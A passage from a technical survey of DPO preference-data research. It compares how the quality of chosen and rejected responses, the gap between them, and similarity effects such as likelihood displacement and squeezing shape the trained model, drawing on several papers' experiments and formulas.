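| Best / worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
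| Low / worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the worst rejected responses with high-grade ones lowered performance by 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen responses with low-grade ones lowered it by 10.7. Pairing the best chosen responses with high-grade rejected ones gave results almost eight points higher than pairing low-grade chosen responses with the worst rejected ones, despite the narrower gap.

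A second experiment on UltraFeedback separated the two factors more carefully, using six datasets.

| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, high quality | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Small gap, high quality | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
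| Large gap, low quality | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Small gap, low quality | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With the gap held roughly constant, better responses added 8.7 points in the large-gap datasets and 7.1 in the small-gap ones. With identical chosen responses, which isolate the gap's effect, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from a wider gap at constant chosen quality. But those comparisons don't isolate the gap's effect, because the chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets were also better, by 0.58 and 1.44 reward points.

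The 7-to-9-point gains came from improving both responses at once, and by different amounts, so the effects are easier to compare per reward point. Raising both responses by one reward point increased win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while lowering only the rejected response by one reward point increased it by 0.3 to 0.9. On this evidence, spending money on better chosen responses improves win rate several times as much as spending it on finding worse rejected ones.

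The grades may differ in more than quality, because the responses came from the original UltraFeedback models, the newer Tulu 3 version of the dataset and Mistral models. If the best grade contains more answers from recent models, some of its advantage on AlpacaEval may come from style. Scores on other tests changed less. Going from low to best chosen responses against the worst rejected ones raised MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.4 to 64.8, and GSM8K from 79.3 to 80.4. The experiments also provide little evidence about very small gaps, since even the smallest average gap, for the low/worst pairs on Open Assistant 2, was 1.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means the better response has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

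### Does the chosen response set a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues support their experiments with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose that, for one prompt, the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. If someone sees responses $a$ and $b$ from such a pair without the label, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

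$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}.$$

DPO is in effect a logistic regression that predicts the label from the implicit margin, $\beta[\rho_\theta(a)-\rho_\theta(b)]$. The best prediction makes that margin equal to the logarithm of the odds, so $\beta\rho_\theta(y)$ must equal $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

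This has the same form as the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in place of the reward. It doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. A response gains probability if the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones is high compared with that of other responses. A small $\beta$ exaggerates the differences in this ratio.

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, worth 0, 1 and 2 points. The reference model writes the rejected answers, so their distribution is the same as the reference model's.

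| Distribution | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Chosen | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.72 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 |

At $\beta=0.5$, for example, the three weights before normalising are $0.5\times0.4^2=0.08$, $0.3\times1^2=0.3$ and $0.2\times2.5^2=1.25$.

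Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen responses as a ceiling on performance, arguing from the case of $\beta=1$, where the optimum equals the chosen distribution, that one can't reasonably expect a model to produce much better answers. But they trained at $\beta=0.1$, where their formula puts the optimum well above the chosen responses' average. The formula does imply a weaker limit, because it gives no probability to answers that never appear among the chosen responses. The policy can therefore do better than the average chosen response but not better than the best one.

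The formula also doesn't measure quality directly. If a strange wrong answer made up 2% of the chosen responses and 0.1% of the rejected ones, its ratio would be 20, far above the 2.5 for answer C, and a small $\beta$ would favour it over everything else. The independence assumption is doubtful in practice too, because when a judge labels the better of two responses as chosen, knowing one response tells you something about the other. Real datasets often contain just one pair per prompt, so the network must learn what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses by generalising across prompts.

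The formula helps explain why the quality of the rejected response made so little difference. Suppose a bad answer makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses. The ratio of its chosen to rejected frequency is 0.01 if it makes up 10% of the rejected responses and 0.002 if it makes up 50%. Training suppresses it in both cases, so replacing bad rejected answers with worse ones changes little. Pan and colleagues cite a result consistent with this from Khaki and colleagues (2024), who paired the best of several sampled responses with either the worst or a random one and found similar performance.

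### Weak responses paired with weaker ones

Geng and colleagues hypothesize that training on preference pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen responses, provided that each chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way. Under this "delta learning hypothesis", pairs can help even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would be useless or harmful.

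One experiment used UltraFeedback after removing every response by a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. The strongest model whose responses remained was Vicuna-33B, an older model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining preference pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, and DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

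Geng and colleagues then defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, so that they could control it exactly. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They trained the model on responses with fixed numbers of sections and counted how many it wrote afterward.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
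| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers reduced the number of sections, as expected. DPO with the same answers as chosen responses and two-section answers as rejected ones increased it almost fourteenfold. This wasn't a general effect of preference training, because in the two DPO controls, reversing the pairs reduced the number of sections and removing the difference in section count left it almost unchanged.

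The optimum formula doesn't allow this result, because every chosen answer had three sections and the formula gives no probability to an answer with 80. The model must have generalised from "three rather than two" to "more". This generalisation makes delta learning possible, but it can also go badly wrong. In the paper's example, the trained model put nearly every word in bold, which satisfies the experiment's definition of quality but makes the answer close to unreadable.

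A test with ordinary answers gave a much smaller effect. Geng and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. The 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

### Matching a stronger recipe

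The larger test used the prompts from Tulu 3. The original recipe collects responses from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and uses GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, and they used no judge. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation, and leaving out GPT-4o saved roughly $10,000.

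| Benchmark | Qwen 3B, source of the chosen responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | After DPO on Qwen pairs | After DPO on Tulu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
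| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead is best treated as a tie, since Geng and colleagues report the best of five random seeds after tuning the settings, and the Tulu 3 team also picked its best seed. Even a tie is surprising, because GPT-4o rated the chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for Tulu 3's.

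The Qwen model was no stronger than the Tülu model on average, but it was stronger on some benchmarks. On MATH it was twice as accurate, so its answers to mathematical prompts were strong training data. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the trained Tülu model roughly matched the Qwen model but did not surpass it. IFEval is much better evidence for the hypothesis, because the Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, scored seven points below the Tülu model before training, and the Tülu model still gained seven points. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model's win rate was about twice that of the Qwen model. The quality of the chosen responses may still limit what a model can gain, but the trained model can surpass the model that wrote them.

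Geng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 5 or 10, but their version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. The chosen responses average 709 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and at that length a $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to about 0.007 in the ordinary loss. These runs, too, were therefore below $\beta=1$, the range where the optimum lies beyond the chosen distribution.

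Pairs from weaker models helped less. Training on Llama 3B responses chosen over Llama 1B responses raised the student's average to 61.1. Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B raised it to 59.3, even though Qwen 1.5B itself averages 45.8, more than 11 points below the student. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 from training on that model's own preference data.

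Model size works fairly well as the label. GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o slightly lowered the average score, to 62.9. But the larger model was worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). On three tests of this, Qwen 3B scored 57.6 and Qwen 1.5B scored 71.1. Training on their pairs lowered the Tülu model's score on these tests from 90.1 to 74.7. Tulu 3's own data also lowered it, to 79.1, so part of the loss probably comes from the prompts. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rest occurred because the chosen responses tended to be less safe than the rejected ones.

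### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response?

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 possible pairings. Geng and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 prompts for each pairing, always with the larger model's answer as chosen, and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 answers from every model on a five-point scale. Average performance after DPO rose with the gap between the paired models' ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tulu 3 data followed the same curve, although it was produced differently. Pairing the 72-billion model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse, so using a larger model for the chosen answers did not guarantee a gain.

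Geng and colleagues then grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and took the best result in each group. Responses from Qwen 1.5B gave a smaller gain than the rest. Once the model writing them was about as strong as the student, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, improved the student only when the responses came from a stronger model, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still improved the student more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. The researchers caution that the student had already been fine-tuned on strong responses, which may have reduced the gain from further SFT.

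### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler learner. The inputs $x$ are random vectors from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. The correct label is 1 on one side of the plane perpendicular to a vector $\theta^*$ and 0 on the other. A model is also a vector, and it labels inputs in the same way using its own perpendicular plane. Its error rate is the angle between it and $\theta^*$ divided by 180°, so a model with 80% accuracy is at an angle of 36° to $\theta^*$.

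Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input, and $\theta_c$ is more accurate. The student, $\theta_0$, learns to prefer $\theta_c$'s labels, $y_c$, to $\theta_r$'s labels, $y_r$, by minimising $-[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)]$. The cosines of the angles that $\theta_c$, $\theta_r$ and $\theta_0$ make with $\theta^*$ are $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$.

1. The gradient for one input is $-(y_c-y_r)\,x$. It is zero wherever the teachers agree, so the mistakes they share have no effect.
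2. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along $v=\theta_c/\|\theta_c\|-\theta_r/\|\theta_r\|$, the difference between the teachers' directions.
3. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, however bad both are.
4. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm if it lines up with the student's own error. If $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, the student improves at first when
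$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle.$$
5. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. The right-hand side is then close to zero, and the condition holds for most pairs of teachers.

The rest of the proof shows that training on small batches stays close enough to the average update to preserve the improvement. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem requires about 2,000 dimensions for at least 90% of teacher pairs to improve the student.

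The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the teachers' errors in that example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach an accuracy of at most about 80.2%. Training too long lowers accuracy because the student's direction approaches $v$, which is only about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. The gain is larger when the teachers make similar mistakes, since those cancel in step 1. With a correlation of 0.9 between the teachers' errors, the best accuracy would be about 81.6%. Two language models from the same family probably share many errors, which could be one reason pairing them works. Geng and colleagues always paired models within a family, so their experiments don't test this.

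### Where the two studies agree

One paper measures quality with a reward model whose scores have no fixed range, and the other uses GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5. Scores on one scale can't be converted exactly to the other, but several of the papers' findings match.

Both studies found diminishing returns from a wider gap. Pan and colleagues found that more than tripling the gap, from 1.34 to 4.51, added 0.8 points when the chosen responses stayed the same. Geng and colleagues found no further gain once the gap exceeded 0.55 points on their scale. In both studies, even the weakest chosen responses were useful, but they gave smaller gains than better ones. The weakest of the six UltraFeedback datasets had an average chosen score of −6.59, and training on it still raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%, although the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 72.3.

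They disagree about what happens once the chosen responses are good. In the first table above, going from high to best chosen responses added 5.6 points, with no sign of levelling off. The gap was already above 5 in both cases, so little of that gain can come from widening it. The best responses were also well above the student's level, since SFT on them alone took the win rate to 35.8%. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses hardly mattered in this region.

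The two papers disagree partly because they use different tests. Pan and colleagues found large effects on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the eleven benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average. For the UltraFeedback pairs with the worst rejected responses, the average across all five of Pan and colleagues' benchmarks is 59.8 with low-grade chosen responses and 64.3 with the best, a difference of 4.5 points, compared with 10.7 on AlpacaEval 2 alone. Tuning may also explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues trained on every dataset with the same settings, while Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ for each dataset and then took the best result for each source of chosen responses, which tends to even out differences. Scoring both papers' datasets and the starting model's own answers with a single judge would show how much their quality ranges overlap.

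For someone building a dataset, the papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Higher-quality chosen responses are worth having if the price is reasonable, especially when the aim is to score well with a judge. Otherwise, a clear gap between two modest models can provide much of the benefit, as long as the larger model is better at whatever the training is meant to improve.

### Strong-over-weak pairs in released models

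Developers of open models have begun to build pairs in this way. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the Italian company Engineering Group that has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They generated responses for its preference training with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and credit the approach to an earlier open model, SmolLM3. They don't say which model's responses are the chosen ones, but the pairing makes sense only if they are the larger model's. The prompts come from the SFT data, and the pairs total about a billion tokens, some with written-out reasoning and some with short answers.

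After this stage, the model's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53 to 70, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 50.7 to 57.3. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report no run with a different kind of pair, and the final model is a weighted average of several checkpoints, so these gains can't be credited to the strong-over-weak design alone. The gains also don't show whether a model can learn from weak data, because Qwen3-32B, which also wrote some of the SFT answers that EngGPT2 had learned to imitate, is much stronger than EngGPT2. Pairing Qwen3-32B with a model about a fiftieth of its size gives both a strong chosen response and a very wide gap, so the design should work according to either paper.

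## When does a correctly labelled pair make the model worse?

A preference pair can harm a model even when the chosen response is better. This can happen through likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely overall but more likely relative to the rejected one. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability the pair loses goes to other responses, which no annotator has compared. The harm depends on which of those responses become more likely.

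### Where the probability goes

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "Never". The preference pair has "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, so "Yes" is not in the pair.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.69 |
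| Intended outcome | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.29 |
| Displacement | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.730 | 0.29 |

The last two rows have the same loss, because in both "No" is nine times as likely as "Never", up from three times at the start. But in the last row the model usually answers "Yes".

If a model had a separate adjustable score for every answer, a DPO step on this pair would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would always gain probability. But a language model computes all its scores from a shared internal state. Suppose, for simplicity, that this state is one number, $h$, for how negative the answer should be, and that raising $h$ by 1 changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by 1, 2 and −1. Training can then raise "No" relative to "Never" only by lowering $h$. Lowering it by 1.1 divides the weight of "No" by 3 and that of "Never"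 by 9, and multiplies that of "Yes" by 3. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives the last row.

There is a general condition behind the example. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

A small training step on a correctly labelled pair lowers the preferred response's log-probability when the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients is larger than the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. In the example, the gradients with respect to $h$ start at 0.2 for the preferred response and 1.2 for the rejected one. The squared length minus the inner product is 0.04 − 0.24 = −0.20, so the preferred response's log-probability falls at first.

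Some decline in the log-probability of chosen responses is expected. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument for this from a later paper by Rafailov and co-workers. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, as they roughly are after SFT on them, their average log-probability must drop as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

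Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which probability moves from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning, by training models on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. They averaged the results over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. When the two answers were opposites, the preferred token could fall just as far ("Yes" over "No" took Llama-3-8B from 0.99 to 0.03), but the gains went to other spellings of "Yes". The effect occurred with a single training prompt, and also in models that had skipped SFT, whereas earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, interference between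 training examples or the SFT stage before DPO.

Their explanation uses the output vector that the network stores for each token. A token outside the pair gains more the better its vector lines up with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they share, in this case the negation, and the remaining direction may well point towards "Yes".

### Scoring the similarity of two responses

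For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes at each position before it predicts the next token. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2.$$

The score is the condition above with the sign reversed and summed embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Their theorem multiplies each product of embeddings by its own coefficient, but the score sets all the coefficients to one because they turn out to be mostly positive. Computing the score takes a single forward pass over the dataset.

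With $S_w=(3,1)$, a rejected response with $S_l=(1,3)$ scores 6 − 10 = −4, while one with $S_l=(6,2)$ scores 20 − 10 = 10. The second $S_l$ is twice $S_w$, which is roughly what a longer response produces. In Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of the two responses are positive, so every extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. Dropping high-scoring pairs would therefore leave a dataset where the chosen response is usually longer. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues filter on a version of the score that uses averages instead of sums.

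"Unintentional Unalignment" tested the unnormalised CHES score by training on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the score's ranking of two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the losses.

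The safety experiment applied DPO to models that already refused most unsafe requests, only to make them refuse more often. The model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals neither caused the drop nor prevented it.

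Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the damage back. The low-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so a much cruder rule that drops pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals might have done nearly as well here. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps in general instruction following, where no such rule is available and displacement may often be harmless.

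A later one-step experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the underlying mechanism. Training on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses close to it in meaning, but hardly affected unrelated ones. Because the chosen response became more likely, the experiment demonstrates the spillover but not the displacement that the paper suggests may follow from it.

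### Pushing down what is already unlikely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traces another cause of harm, besides similarity, to the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. A gradient step that pushes down a response with probability $\pi_l$ lowers its score in proportion to $1-\pi_l$ and raises every other response's score in proportion to that response's own probability. The most likely of the other responses therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows the effect on four possible outputs of one step of size 1, which is much larger than a real step.

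| Probability (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| After pushing down D | 89.0 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| After pushing down A | 74.3 | 19.8 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 1%, raised A's probability by nine percentage points, nearly all of them taken from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If B was the good answer, the step made the model worse, even though D deserved to be rejected. The effect is worst when the rejected response is one the model would hardly ever write, as often happens with a fixed pool of other models' answers. Pushing down A, the most likely output, raises all the others instead.

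DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and for one-token answers to the same prompt that push cancels the boosts exactly. In longer responses the two pushes act in different contexts once the texts diverge, so they cancel only in part. To measure the remaining squeezing, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of many other responses, including paraphrases of both answers. During DPO all of these became less likely, while the margin between chosen and rejected kept growing. Only the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position became more likely, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This was faster than the rise SFT produced in its own training responses (−130 to −90). A model that concentrates this much probability on its top tokens tends to repeat itself.

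*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds the same redistribution in multiclass logistic regression, without a language model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem in models that take images as well as text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

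### When both responses are better than the student's

Geng and colleagues tried 21 pairings of Qwen models, and only two left the student worse than before training. In those two, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The log-likelihoods of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during these runs.

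Geng and colleagues hypothesise that such a fall is particularly harmful when both responses are much stronger than the student, because training then makes the good behaviour in both less likely. They did not test this, and their results complicate it. Training on pairs from the 32-billion and 14-billion models did not take the student below its starting score, although both models are also well above its level. Another explanation is that large models from one family may give very similar responses, a problem the CHES score could detect. Computing the score for all 21 datasets would help distinguish the two explanations.

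### What should the two responses differ in?

Two independently written answers differ in many ways, including content, length, tone and layout, and the label doesn't identify which difference made one better. DPO can use any of them to widen the margin. Differences that recur across prompts have more influence because their updates add up. If the chosen response is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and shorter in the rest, the net push towards length is equivalent to 400 pairs, while a particular error may be corrected in only one. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the runaway increase in bold headings came from a difference of just one heading per pair.

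One way to control this is to make the chosen response by editing the rejected one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) take an answer from the model they are about to train and ask GPT-4 Turbo to improve it while changing little. They compared these pairs with three other kinds, all for the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each kind. The table gives the gains on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The starting scores were 41.45% and 40.5%, respectively.

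| Pairs | Shared tokens | DPO | SFT on chosen | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | 0.55 / 5.05 | 0.65 / 2.70 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Two answers from the model, judged | 39% | 4.00 / 5.20 | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 18% | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the model's | 24% | −5.00 / −3.10 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

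Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a pair of losses explained below. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, so all the figures are biased upward.

In the last row, GPT-4 Turbo wrote each chosen answer from scratch. These answers were good enough that the model improved by imitating them, but DPO that paired them with the model's own answers lowered the score on both versions. This is probably because GPT-4 Turbo and Llama write differently, so the model could lower the loss by moving away from its own style without becoming more accurate. Geng and colleagues drew both responses from one model family, which probably removed much of that difference and may explain why their strong-over-weak pairs usually worked.

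Edited pairs had the best single result on both versions, but their lead over judged pairs from the model itself shrank from 3.0 points in June to 0.6 in August. On AlpacaEval 2, the judged pairs did better, with a best gain of 7.6 points against 5.1 for the edited pairs. Editing can also introduce unrelated changes. In the paper's example, the original answer miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects this to three but adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". DPO on the edited pairs lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. Telling the editor to keep the length and layout fixed would produce pairs with fewer unrelated differences.

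Edited pairs are also where displacement looks most likely, since the two responses share so much. If the average embeddings of the two responses have the same magnitude, the normalised CHES score can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the averages are identical. Identical texts are harmless because their gradients cancel, so the risk comes from pairs that are similar but not the same. Shared wording is a poor way to identify these pairs, because edit distance failed to predict displacement and a small edit that turns a refusal into compliance may change the embeddings considerably. The experiments with edited pairs predate the CHES score, so they don't show what scores such pairs would get.

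The two aims are compatible if the responses differ clearly in the quality that training is meant to change and are alike in everything else. A refusal and a non-refusal by the same model to the same request come close to this. Two refusals, one phrased slightly better than the other, are too similar.

### Protecting the chosen response

Where the pairs can't be made that distinct, the loss can be changed to hold the chosen response up. The simplest change adds an SFT term,

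$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours the chosen response in its own right. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment this prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with such a term the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while that of the rejected ones dropped to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target, so a steady chosen response is no guarantee against other damage. The term also has a cost when the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes, because it trains the model to imitate them.

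D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make the direction depend on that comparison. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, their two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more, which suits a model that is already better than the chosen responses. The results mostly fit this rule. APO-zero did best on the edited pairs, and APO-down did best on the judged answers from other models, about 80% of which came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Deliberate displacement can therefore help, and *AlphaPO* (2025) likewise argues that a controlled amount helps while too much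 does harm. On the edited pairs, replacing DPO with APO-zero added 7.1 points in June but only 0.9 in August, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Plain imitation of GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers worked better than training on them with either version of APO.

The remedy for squeezing is to avoid pushing down hard on responses that are already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the gradient once the rejected response becomes improbable. Ren and Sutherland instead make the rejected response more probable first, by running SFT on both responses before DPO. Before DPO, the model trained this way won 47% of comparisons against one with ordinary SFT, as expected after training on worse answers. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, it won 67% and 54%.

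These changes to training are an alternative to filtering out pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues that difficult and displacement-prone pairs are worth keeping. Its method, MixDPO, orders the data by difficulty, as Selective DPO does, but keeps the hardest pairs. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPO with an added likelihood term and DPOP, a loss that penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. That comparison used general alignment benchmarks, whereas the best evidence for CHES filtering comes from refusals, where displacement does the most harm.

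## Which pairs are worth paying to label?

Filtering a labelled dataset saves computation but not the cost of labelling. When people do the labelling, it can be cheaper to generate many responses and send annotators only a few of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairs that $d$ responses make (28 for eight responses). The pairs have to be chosen before they are labelled, so the selection rule can't be based on whether a pair's label contradicts the policy.

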